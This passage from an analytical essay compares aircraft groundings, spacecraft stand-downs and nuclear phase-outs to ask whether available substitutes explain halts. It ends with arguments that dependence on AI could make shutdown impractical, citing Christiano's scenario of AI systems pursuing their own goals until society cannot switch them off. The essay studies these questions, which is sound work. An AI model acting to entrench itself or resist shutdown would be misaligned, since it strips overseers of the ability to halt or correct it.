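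The comparison isn't conclusive, because the manufacturer's interests had changed too. McDonnell Douglas was still selling the DC-10 and appealed against the order, whereas Boeing no longer made the MD-11 and called for the halt itself. The repairs also differed. Metal fatigue in old freighters required a new part, which may account for much of the extra time.

### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

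On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched downward without a command from its pilots. Airbus traced the event to a computer that helps control pitch and roll, and announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt the computer's data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) attributes the weakness to a software update.

About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320s in service, needed a fix. The agency issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring the fix before each affected aircraft's next flight, with limited exceptions. According to ch-aviation, most could be fixed by restoring the previous software, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights. A smaller group needed new hardware. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AirAsia completes Airbus A320 software rollback within 24 hours under EASA directive* reports that AirAsia, a large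 operator, finished in a day.

Regulators stopped part of one of the world's most widely used fleets over a single incident. They could do so with little disruption because the substitute was an earlier version of the faulty software, so airlines could keep using the same aircraft. Airlines already had long experience with that version, and the equipment could still run it. For most aircraft, the interruption was too short to count as a halt.

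The directive was broader than the rollback usually described. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, pointed out that it required airlines to replace or modify the computer and did not name the old software. In 2026 EASA replaced the directive with one that allows other ways to comply.

This is the closest case to the missing test of a dominant airliner, and it only partly supports the substitute view. It shows that regulators can act quickly even on a huge fleet when the remedy takes hours. No one knows what they would have done if the only remedy had taken six months.

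### Soyuz, the Shuttle and Starliner

On 11 October 2018 a Soyuz rocket failed about two minutes after launch from Kazakhstan. The escape system pulled the capsule clear, and the Russian cosmonaut Aleksey Ovchinin and the American astronaut Nick Hague landed unhurt. No other vehicle carried crews to the International Space Station at the time. The three people on the station had a Soyuz capsule to take them home, but it was certified for only about 200 days in orbit, so they had to leave by late December. If no new crew arrived before then, the station would be empty for the first time since 2000.

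Russian investigators announced within three weeks that workers had bent a sensor while assembling the rocket, which kept one of the boosters from separating cleanly. Soyuz rockets flew several times without crews, and the next crew launched on 3 December, 53 days after the failure. The Russian space agency had planned that launch for 20 December but moved it earlier to keep the station staffed. An accident normally delays the next launch, so this is unusually direct evidence that the lack of a substitute affected a schedule.

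The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. It broke up because insulating foam had come off during launch and torn a hole in its wing. NASA did not launch another Shuttle until 26 July 2005, almost 30 months later. Foam came off again on that flight, and NASA waited nearly another year before the next one.

During the stoppage, Soyuz carried crews to the station and Russian cargo ships supplied it. Supplies were short, so the partners cut the crew from three to two. Construction stopped because it needed the Shuttle's large cargo bay, and no other vehicle could replace it. Soyuz covered the part of the service that people in orbit could not do without, and the rest could be postponed, though the delay had drawbacks.

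The comparison fits the substitute view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the accidents differed in other ways. The Columbia accident killed seven people and exposed a danger present in every Shuttle launch. The Soyuz failure killed nobody, the escape system worked, and inspectors could check other rockets for the same mistake. An agency with a second vehicle might also have resumed Soyuz flights in two months, though it would have had less reason to bring the launch forward.

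In 2024 NASA had a second vehicle, SpaceX's Crew Dragon, when Boeing's Starliner malfunctioned. Starliner took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June for a stay of about eight days. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and helium was leaking from the system that feeds them. Boeing argued that the capsule was safe enough to bring the astronauts back, but NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave. On 24 August the agency decided to return Starliner empty and bring the astronauts home on Crew Dragon. Starliner landed safely two weeks later.

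To use Dragon, NASA had to leave two astronauts off its next flight to free the seats, and Wilmore and Williams did not get home until March 2025. But because it had Dragon, NASA could act on doubt, without proving that Starliner was dangerous, as the FDA did with heparin once another company could supply the market. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to choose between Starliner and seats on a Soyuz, which would have taken longer to arrange. NASA's leaders also spoke of Columbia and Challenger, the Shuttle lost in 1986, when they explained the decision, so the memory of past blame influenced them too.

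### How the cases compare with the rival explanations

| Case | Hazard | Fleet or share | Substitute | Halt | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC-10, 1979 | Engine separation; 273 deaths | 138 US aircraft | Other airliners, with crowding | Yes | 37 days; about two weeks in Europe |
| Older 737, 1990s | Rudder fault; 157 deaths | Over 1,000 in the US | Far too few aircraft | No | Repairs over many years |
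| Shuttle, 2003 | Foam damage; 7 deaths | All US crewed launches | Soyuz for crews, none for construction | Yes | Almost 30 months |
| Soyuz, 2018 | Booster failure; no deaths | All crew flights to the station | None | Yes | 53 days |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Software fault; 346 deaths | 3% of main US fleet | Other and leased airliners | Yes | 20 months |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Panel blew out; no deaths | 171 aircraft | Other airliners | Yes | About three weeks |
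| Starliner, 2024 | Thruster failures; no deaths | One capsule | Crew Dragon | Yes, for crew | Crew home six months after it left |
| MD-11, 2025 | Engine separation; 15 deaths | Small share of UPS and FedEx fleets | Other aircraft and trucks | Yes | Six months |
| A320, 2025 | Corrupted data; no deaths | About 6,000 aircraft | Earlier software | Mostly too brief to count | Hours for most |

The longest halts came when something else could carry the most urgent traffic, and Soyuz, which had no substitute, returned to flight quickly. But the MAX 9 returned even sooner despite having plenty of substitutes, which suggests that a substitute makes a long halt possible but doesn't cause it.

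The length of a halt does not always depend on how quickly investigators find the cause. They understood the software's part in the MAX crashes within about a month, yet the halt lasted another 19 months. The FAA grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after battery fires that killed nobody, and let it return that spring with a redesigned battery system, although nobody yet knew why the original batteries had failed.

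The durations fit much better with the time needed to make a repair that regulators would trust. Airlines could reload the A320's old software in hours and check a MAX 9's bolts in a day. The MAX needed new software, new training and a review by regulators who no longer trusted Boeing. Repair time also explains Soyuz, so most of the durations in the table would make sense even if substitutes had no influence.

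The two explanations overlap, though, because officials decide what counts as an adequate repair. European regulators accepted inspections for the DC-10 while the FAA was still waiting for its engineers' reports. Whether officials accept a quick remedy or wait for a better one can depend on how much pressure they are under to restore service and whether they have spare aircraft.

Evidence of danger is a better guide to the decision to begin a halt than the availability of substitutes. Before the DC-10 and the MAX were grounded, the evidence of danger changed but the supply of other aircraft did not. The FAA's orders for the MAX 9 and MD-11 rest on the finding that the same unsafe condition was likely in other aircraft of the type. They include no test for alternatives like the one in chemicals law. Officials may still have considered alternatives but seen no need to mention them because they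 knew passengers could take other airliners.

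## The test from nuclear power

Some forecasts about AI use nuclear power as an analogy because a country that closes all its reactors halts the whole technology there. Countries also differ widely in how much power they have available to replace their reactors. If a halt depends on having a substitute, we would expect governments to keep reactors off where other power stations or imports can cover the loss, and to restart them where they cannot.

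### Germany's eight reactors

On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, the German government suspended its plan to run reactors for longer and then took eight older ones out of service. By the end of May it had decided never to restart those eight and to close the other nine by 2022.

Germany could easily spare the eight reactors. Its power stations had a capacity of 172 gigawatts in 2010, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). About 120 gigawatts of that was non-renewable, and demand peaked at around 80 gigawatts. The eight reactors accounted for 8.4 gigawatts, and two of them, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had barely run since 2007. The network regulator worried about winter supply in the south and considered keeping one reactor on standby, but in August 2011 it chose fossil-fuel plants instead,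 some of them in Austria.

But Germany had much the same spare capacity in the autumn of 2010, when the same government extended the lives of its reactors by an average of 12 years. Neither an improvement in the substitutes nor a deterioration in the reactors occurred in the six months between the two decisions.

Politics had changed much more. An estimated 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests in the weeks after the accident. On 27 March an election was held in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Chancellor Angela Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industrialists that the coming elections had influenced the shutdown, though the industry federation said the minutes were wrong. Merkel's party lost control of the state anyway, and a Green became its premier.

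France drew about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors and closed none of them in response to Fukushima. The substitute view predicts this, since France's neighbors could not have replaced that much power. But the French nuclear industry also had strong political protection, because it supplied most of the country's power and belonged largely to the state, so the case fits both explanations.

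### What replaced the German reactors

In Germany, coal replaced far more of the lost nuclear power than imported electricity did, though people often mention imports as the substitute. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 is not a reliable way to measure this, because coal also became cheaper over that period and wind and solar power grew quickly.

Jarvis and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. The model predicts how hard each power plant runs from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They treated each border connection as another power plant, one that could run in reverse when Germany exported. Then they estimated output for 2010 to 2017 twice, once with the closures that took place and once with the closed reactors still running at 80 percent of capacity. The difference between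 the two is the estimated effect of the closures, which by 2017 included two more reactors:

| Source | Average change per year (terawatt-hours) | Share of the lost nuclear output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | −53.2 | |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | 54% |
| Net imports | +10.2 | 19% |
| Gas | +8.3 | 16% |
| Remainder, probably mostly lignite (brown coal) | +6.2 | 12% |

Even the imports were mostly a reduction in Germany's exports. Germany sold more power abroad than it bought in every year of the study, with net exports reaching 33.5 terawatt-hours in 2017, and it would have exported more if the reactors had kept running.

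These averages cover almost seven years, so they include plants that companies opened after the decision. A second analysis in the same paper shows that Germany already had a substitute in March 2011. It compares the 12 months before the shutdown with the 12 months after, when companies could do little except run their existing plants harder. At any given level of demand, nuclear output fell by roughly 5 gigawatts on average. Output from hard coal rose by 2 to 3 gigawatts and output from gas by about 2, with gas adding as much as 6 when demand was highest.

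But the substitute was dirty. The 2020 working paper estimates that pollution from the extra coal and gas killed about 1,100 people a year. It puts the total cost of the closures at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for those deaths. A second method, which used readings from air-pollution monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometers of a plant, gave about 540 deaths a year, valued at $4.3 billion. Valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million lowers the total cost to $6.4 billion.

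The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), lowered the range to €3–8 billion a year. emLab's summary of the published study, *Out of phase*, adds that the effects lasted through 2019 and remained after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

Other estimates vary widely. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. Much depends on which fuel the reactors would have displaced, so a single death toll for the phase-out deserves little trust, but it is much less doubtful that the phase-out increased deaths and emissions.

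These closures would probably have failed the arithmetic rule for when halting is worth the cost, even though the substitute covered nearly all the lost power. The working paper values the reduced risk of accidents and the avoided nuclear waste at only about $0.2 billion a year. It also calculates how likely an accident would have to be to justify bringing the closures forward by ten years. The phase-out costs $12 billion a year for 21 years, or about $250 billion, and an accident like Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so the chance of such an accident in Germany over those 21 years would have to be one in three. With the lowest phase-out cost in the published version, it would still have to be roughly 10 percent. The most pessimistic estimate of global accident rates that Jarvis and colleagues cite implies a chance of about 1 percent for Germany, given its share of the world's reactors.

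A very risk-averse government might still have closed the reactors, and more than 81 percent of Germans surveyed in 2015 supported the phase-out. Having a substitute did not create that preference, but it let the government act on it without power cuts.

The substitute may also have weakened opposition to the phase-out. The four companies that owned the reactors opposed it, but they also owned many coal and gas plants. Annual operating profits fell by $1.6 billion for nuclear plants, but rose by about $0.4 billion for lignite plants and $0.3 billion for hard coal plants. The companies' profits fell overall, but by less than if outsiders had owned the substitutes.

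### The last three German reactors

Germany's three remaining reactors supplied about 6 percent of its electricity in 2022 and were due to close on 31 December. Russia had cut off Germany's gas, and faults and maintenance had stopped around half of the French reactors, so Germany could rely less on its neighbors. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended a dispute within his coalition by keeping all three German reactors available until 15 April 2023. The operators used the fuel they had and ordered no new fuel.

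When replacement power became scarce and expensive, the government postponed the closures for one winter, which closely matches the substitute view. Public fear explains the eventual closures poorly, because 59 percent of respondents called them wrong in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that April. By then the closures depended on a 2011 law and on the Greens, a governing party that had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement.

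### Japan's shutdown and the restart at Oi

Japan's reactors all stopped without any government ordering a nationwide shutdown. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked for one plant, Hamaoka, to close in May 2011. Most of the other surviving reactors stopped one at a time for routine inspections, and their operators could not get the political and local consent they needed to restart them. The last reactor shut down on 5 May 2012, almost 14 months after the accident.

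Japan had used those months to find replacements for nuclear power, which had provided about 30 percent of its electricity. Power companies ran their gas and oil plants much harder, and imports of liquefied gas rose by about a quarter in two years. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15 percent. Carmakers moved shifts to weekends, and peak demand in the Tokyo region was about 18 percent lower than in the summer of 2010, which had been hotter.

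Unlike Germany, Japan had no power cables to other countries. Its eastern and western grids also run at different frequencies, and the converters between them could carry only about 1 gigawatt, so power saved in Tokyo was of little use in Osaka. Officials forecast a shortfall of up to 15 percent there, and Noda used that forecast to justify restarting the Oi reactors.

Demand in the Kansai region peaked at about 27 gigawatts in August 2012, below the forecast of about 30 for a very hot year. If other supply had matched the forecast, the shortfall without Oi that summer would have been about 5 percent instead of 15. That was close to the few percentage points Noda thought people could save, and neighboring utilities might have covered some of it. If stopping a technology creates its own substitute, we would expect warnings to be exaggerated in this way. But officials had to prepare for a heatwave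 they could not rule out, and people saved power partly because they had heard the warnings.

In September 2013 the Oi reactors stopped again for inspection. Japan then ran without nuclear power for almost two years, until a reactor at Sendai, in the southwest, started up in August 2015. The country got through two summers without rolling blackouts, though the government estimated that the extra fuel cost more than ¥3 trillion a year.

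These two years make Japan the best counterexample to the substitute claim. It had lost a much larger share of its power than Germany had in 2011, and it could not import electricity. Its replacements were costly and, at first, barely sufficient, but most reactors stayed off. In 2014, gas, oil and lower electricity use were making up for most of the lost nuclear power, so a defender of the claim can fairly say that Japan had a working substitute by then. In May 2011, however, about 17 reactors were still running, and nobody knew whether the country could manage without them.

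The restart at Oi supports the claim only in part. It was the only restart between 2012 and 2015, and it took place in the region with the worst forecast power shortage, which the government gave as its main reason. Utilities wanted many more reactors back, so if their influence had decided the matter, they should have won more than the two that Kansai needed for the summer.

### The slow return of Japan's reactors

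Japan had 54 reactors in 2011, and 15 have restarted since then, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026). JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, counts 33 reactors still in the fleet, so more than half of those have not restarted. Oi 4, one of the two reactors that Noda restarted, had the country's best operating record in fiscal 2025.

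Power shortages do not explain well the order in which the reactors restarted. Most of the restarted reactors are in western Japan, where several utilities had relied heavily on nuclear power, but most also differ in design from Fukushima's. Hokkaido, the northern island, is a better test. The three reactors at its Tomari plant have the same design as most of those in the west and used to supply around 40 percent of the island's electricity, and Hokkaido has only weak grid links to the rest of the country. In September 2018 an earthquake blacked out the whole island. Yet the utility, which had applied to restart all three reactors in July 2013, did not get its first approval until July 2025, and that covered only one of them, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

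Regulators and courts mattered more. The new regulator refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because of an active fault under the site. In March 2016 a district court ordered Kansai Electric, which runs Oi, to shut a reactor at its Takahama plant that had restarted only weeks before. Neither decision had much to do with the supply of other power.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant, went almost 15 years without nuclear power before it restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in early 2026. It had already put off restarting the next reactor until 2029 or 2030, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that the company announced a further delay in November after finding a construction problem. Meanwhile, Japan has generated less electricity from gas every year since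 2017, as reactors returned and solar power grew, so nuclear power is gradually replacing part of the gas generation that had substituted for it.

### Deaths from dearer electricity

Imported fuel made Japanese electricity more expensive, especially in regions that had depended most on reactors. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these regional differences to estimate the effect on health. They found that as prices rose, people used less electricity and more died in very cold weather. Their estimate is about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population. They concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

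That comparison is less certain than the finding that higher electricity prices caused deaths. In a research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and 130 projected deaths from radiation, a total of 1,362. The estimated number of deaths from higher prices in the cities is lower than this, so the claim depends on extending the estimate to the rest of Japan. Scaling it by population would give about 4,600 deaths, if people elsewhere responded to prices in the same way. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, although its count includes people who fled the earthquake and tsunami. A revised version of the paper omits the comparison from its abstract but keeps a similar claim in the text.

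It is also difficult to separate the effect of prices from other causes. The government was urging people to save power, and some may have turned down their heating for that reason. But the estimate may understate the total death toll, because it covers only deaths in the cold and leaves out those from burning more coal, oil and gas.

A larger problem is that the deaths from the 2011 accident are the wrong benchmark for the halt. Keeping reactors off in 2013 could only prevent a future accident, so the halt should be judged against the chance of another accident multiplied by its harm, as in the German study. By that measure, the halt might look worse than the paper suggests, or better if Japan's reactors were unusually exposed to earthquakes.

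### Armenia, Ukraine and Sweden

Armenia comes closest to a controlled test, because it later lost its substitute for nuclear power while its reactors stayed on the same earthquake-prone ground. In December 1988 an earthquake killed at least 25,000 people in the north of the country. It did not damage the two reactors at Metsamor, but Soviet authorities closed them early in 1989 because they feared another earthquake. Armenia was then part of a regional Soviet grid and could use power and fuel from its neighbors.

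Then the Soviet Union broke up, and Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan and Turkey closed their borders, and saboteurs repeatedly damaged the gas pipeline through Georgia. In the worst winters of the early 1990s, households had electricity for an hour or two a day, and people cut down trees for heat. The government decided in 1993 to reopen the newer reactor and restarted it in late 1995, with Russian help. When the European Union later pressed Armenia to close the reactor, the government said it needed replacement power first.

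The test isn't perfect, because an independent government had taken over from Moscow and the engineers had added earthquake protection. But it is hard to imagine the restart without the shortage.

In Ukraine, the plant that had the accident stayed in use. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and Soviet authorities restarted two of the other three reactors later that year and the third in December 1987. Ukraine's parliament voted in the early 1990s to close the plant, then reversed the decision in 1993 because the country was short of energy. A fire permanently shut down one reactor in 1991, another closed in 1996, and the last ran until 15 December 2000.

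That final date fits the substitute view only loosely. In 1995 Ukraine had agreed with the G7 and the European Commission to close Chernobyl by 2000 in return for help that included finishing two reactors elsewhere. Those reactors did not start up until 2004, but by 2000 economic collapse had cut Ukraine's demand for electricity so far that it could do without Chernobyl's output. Foreign governments wanted the closure more than Ukraine did, and the promise of money persuaded Ukraine to agree. Moscow did not need public consent to restart the plant in 1986, so its decision is little evidence of how voters would have weighed the danger against the lost electricity.

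Sweden made the closure of one nuclear reactor conditional on replacing its output. Parliament decided in 1997 to close both reactors at Barsebäck, which lies across a narrow strait from Copenhagen and had long angered the Danes. The first closed in 1999. The second was to close by July 2001, but only if new generation and energy saving could make up for the lost electricity. The government decided more than once that they could not, and the reactor ran until 31 May 2005.

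The condition delayed the closure by almost four years. But the government that judged whether replacement power was sufficient also wanted the reactor closed, and it settled on 2005 after talks with the industry about a wider phase-out had failed. Sweden also wasn't responding to an emergency. Barsebäck therefore shows how a government can delay a planned closure until a substitute is ready, but it may not have time to do that after a disaster.

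### Reversals in Belgium and Taiwan

Belgium decided in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors. When gas ran short after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it negotiated with the owner, the French company Engie, to keep the two newest running until 2035, but it still closed the other five. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) lists one closure in September 2022 and another in January 2023, both during the gas crisis, and three more in 2025.

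Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025, and the government now wants to buy all seven reactors. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* reports that the government has stopped their dismantling and that critics fear for safety and cost. The government and the owner still disagreed about the price in November 2026 and gave themselves until 12 December to settle it. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that Prime Minister De Wever has drafted laws for a forced takeover. Incumbent companies do not always defend their technology, and a government that wants to keep plants running may have to take them from an owner who would rather sell or close them.

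Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, and the Fukushima accident gave its campaign new momentum, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). After winning office in 2016, the party let each reactor close when its 40-year licence expired and planned to get half the island's electricity from imported liquefied gas. The last reactor stopped in May 2025, so power companies had nine years to prepare, and the gas plants did replace the reactors.

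The gas then became expensive. Liu (2026) reports in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* that by the end of August 2026 the surge in world fuel prices had added more than NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) to the state power company's gas costs, and business groups were calling for a faster nuclear restart. On 28 November about 62 percent of voters backed a return to nuclear power in a referendum. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes that the result neither repeals existing law nor restarts a reactor. According to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026), the regulator finished reviewing the Maanshan plant's restart plan in September, and the economics minister has given 2028 as the earliest restart date.

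Cost explains much of the change of mood, but the party that called the referendum had built all of Taiwan's operating reactors when it was in power and had never shared the other party's opposition to nuclear power. Voters had also rejected the phase-out law in 2018, when gas was cheaper, but the government kept closing reactors.

### Where shortages decided and where politics did

Power shortages are a better explanation for why reactors restarted or kept running than for why they closed. Armenia, Ukraine in 1993, Japan at Oi, and Germany in its last winter of nuclear power all ran reactors that many people wanted closed, and their governments cited a lack of power as the reason. Three of these governments kept or restored little more than the shortage required: one reactor in Armenia, two at Oi, and three in Germany for three and a half months. Incumbents' influence would not predict such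 narrow exceptions.

Replacement power alone does not explain why countries closed reactors. Germany had the same spare capacity before and after its government reversed its position, and Taiwan's parties had taken sides on nuclear power decades before anyone compared gas with uranium. Ample replacement power made reactors easier to close, but several countries with spare capacity, including the United States, closed none because of Fukushima.

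Whether reactors run by default also matters a great deal. A Japanese reactor that had stopped for inspection needed consent to restart, so it stayed off during a stalemate. In most other countries, reactors kept running unless someone ordered them to stop. Japan's long halt might have been far shorter if its operators had not needed anyone's consent.

The German and Japanese health studies suggest that a working substitute should be defined as one whose noticeable drawbacks people will accept, rather than one whose drawbacks they will accept overall. Deaths from coal smoke or cold homes hardly affected either country's decisions, while a forecast of power cuts led to the restart of two reactors within weeks. Blackouts are obvious to everyone, whereas nobody can identify which deaths the smoke caused. A substitute that prevents blackouts can therefore be politically acceptable even if it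 kills more people than the technology it replaces.

A power shortage can bring a reactor back quickly only if staff have kept it ready. Oi had its operators and fuel in place and was producing power within about three weeks of the government's decision to restart it. Armenia needed about two years to restart Metsamor after deciding to reopen it, and Taiwan expects a plant that closed in 2025 to restart in 2028 at the earliest.

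## The argument that dependence on AI would leave no substitute

Germany and Japan could replace much of their nuclear power by running other power stations more. Writers have worried since the 1860s that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that nothing else could do the work. Recent versions of this argument are about AI.

### From Butler to Christiano

The English novelist Samuel Butler raised the idea in 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He urged people to destroy every machine, and added that if they found this impossible, they were already the machines' servants. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar in an imaginary country argues that people who lost all their machines, and the knowledge of how to make them, would die out within six weeks. His compatriots destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years but keep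 their older tools to fall back on.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, revived the worry about depending on machines in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had killed three people with homemade bombs. In the passage, nobody hands power to machines on purpose. People let machines make more decisions because the results are better, until society becomes too complex for people to run. By then, Kaczynski wrote, "turning them off would amount to suicide." Joy condemned the bombings but saw some merit in the reasoning.

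The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more specific route in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Automated systems take over more of the economy's work, and people tolerate occasional failures because they can repair them. Eventually society depends on these systems so much that it could not recover if many failed together. Christiano thought the breakdown might start during another crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. His second story, from 2021, added competition, which makes it hard for any one country to hold back. His accounts involve AI systems that pursue their own goals, but the point about dependence would also apply to systems that simply break.

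### The argument in its current form

A company can have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system and still find it hard to do so because it has no other way to do the work. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about finance, logistics, medicine and other essential services. They do not think this is inevitable, since fallback systems and people who still know the work would make a shutdown easier. Their paper analyses how things could go wrong and does not estimate how likely that is.

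*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), applies a similar argument to American infrastructure. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. As AI displaces workers, they expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, which exposed them to cyberattacks they still struggle with. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

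The full argument has four steps:

1. AI spreads through many industries at the same time, so no untouched industry can take over the work.
2. Employers cut the staff who used to do the work, and the people who remain lose practice or never learn it.
3. Competing AI models cannot fill the gap, because they have the same faults or because one order stops them all.
4. By the time AI can cause a disaster bad enough to justify a halt, the halt itself would do enormous damage.

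Under the rule given earlier, a halt is worthwhile when pH > V(1 − s). Wider use of AI, like a larger aircraft fleet, raises both the expected harm (pH) and the value of the service (V). Wider use makes a halt harder to justify only if V grows faster than pH or if the share that a substitute can cover (s) falls. The argument therefore depends heavily on what happens to workers' skills and to competing models.

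A disaster could also directly make a halt more harmful if people need AI to respond to the disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki note that defenders use AI to find weaknesses and monitor networks, while attackers can use similar abilities against them. If a government responded to an AI-assisted cyberattack by stopping every model, it would take AI away from the defenders but perhaps not from the attackers.

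### Acemoglu and Lensman on being unable to switch back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents a model in which industries can get stuck with a technology after it proves harmful. Each industry starts with an old technology and can adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, each industry that has adopted it has some chance of being unable to switch back, and every industry still using it does lasting harm.

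For an industry whose old technology produces O a year and whose new one produces N, adoption is worthwhile for society when

N − O > h · η · [O/(r − a) + (d − 1) · N/(r − b)].

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, h is the chance of a disaster this year and η (eta) is the chance of being stuck afterwards. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the output the industry can no longer get from the old technology plus the harm the new one does beyond the value of its own output. The new technology's total harm is d times its output. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are a and b, and r is the rate at which people discount the future.

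Suppose the old technology's yearly output, O, is 100 and improves by 1 percent a year, while the new one's, N, is 120 and improves by 3 percent. Suppose also that the discount rate is 5 percent and that the harm after a disaster would be one and a half times the new technology's output. The loss from being stuck with the new technology is then 5,500, or 55 years of the old output. With a 2 percent chance of disaster this year, adopting now is worthwhile only if the chance of being stuck is below about 18 percent.

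Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Suppose people initially see a 20 percent chance that a disaster will eventually happen and, if one is coming, a 10 percent chance that it happens in any given year. An industry with a 50 percent chance of being unable to return to its old way of working should then wait about six years before adopting the technology, while one with a 10 percent chance should adopt it at once. So anything that keeps the old way of working usable also makes it safer to adopt the new one quickly.

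In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, industries differ in how much harm they could do, so the best plan is for the least dangerous to adopt first and the rest to follow slowly, speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and if future gains are very large, a short delay gives up little by comparison. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because other people bear part of the harm. Where regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, the model supports banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

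Strangely, a disaster in the model does no harm in an industry that can switch back. Airlines could switch back from the 737 MAX within days, but 346 people had already died. The model also leaves out much of what worries people about dependence. It adds up the output of separate industries, so losing electricity would not stop hospitals from working, and one industry's chance of being unable to switch back is unrelated to another's. The model is a good argument for keeping the ability to switch back, but it is not evidence that AI will remove that ability. As their only example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might find it impossible to stop students using ChatGPT.

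### A 68 percent fall in output

If industries depend on one another, a small failure can do far more damage. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, the consultant Neely (2026) reports an example from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times more productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become ten times less productive, output at first falls by 68 percent.

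The argument comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a study of how much automation has contributed to economic growth. They treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so total output depends on the weakest link. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) illustrates the idea with computers. A desktop machine has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because other tasks hold them back.

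How bad a failure would be depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The constant-elasticity formula from the German gas debate gives the first two columns of figures below, with a task share of 1 percent. Those columns assume that workers and machines stay where they are. If they can move to the failed tasks, output becomes

[0.99 + 0.01 · 10^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

as a fraction of normal, where σ is the elasticity. That gives the last column.

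| Elasticity (σ) | Gain if the tasks become 10 times more productive | Loss at first if they become 10 times less productive | Loss after workers and machines have moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 83% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 8% | 4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The reported 68 percent therefore corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main assumption, which would give a fall of 39 percent, while 0.5 would give a fall of 8 percent. They warn in that version that its numbers may change, and they issued a new version in November.

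They justify the low number by citing estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the economy, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and arguing that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that. They also note that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computers have become vastly more powerful, as one would expect if cheap computing cannot make up for scarcity elsewhere. But both kinds of evidence come from gradual change over years, and we can learn little from either about the week after a sudden halt.

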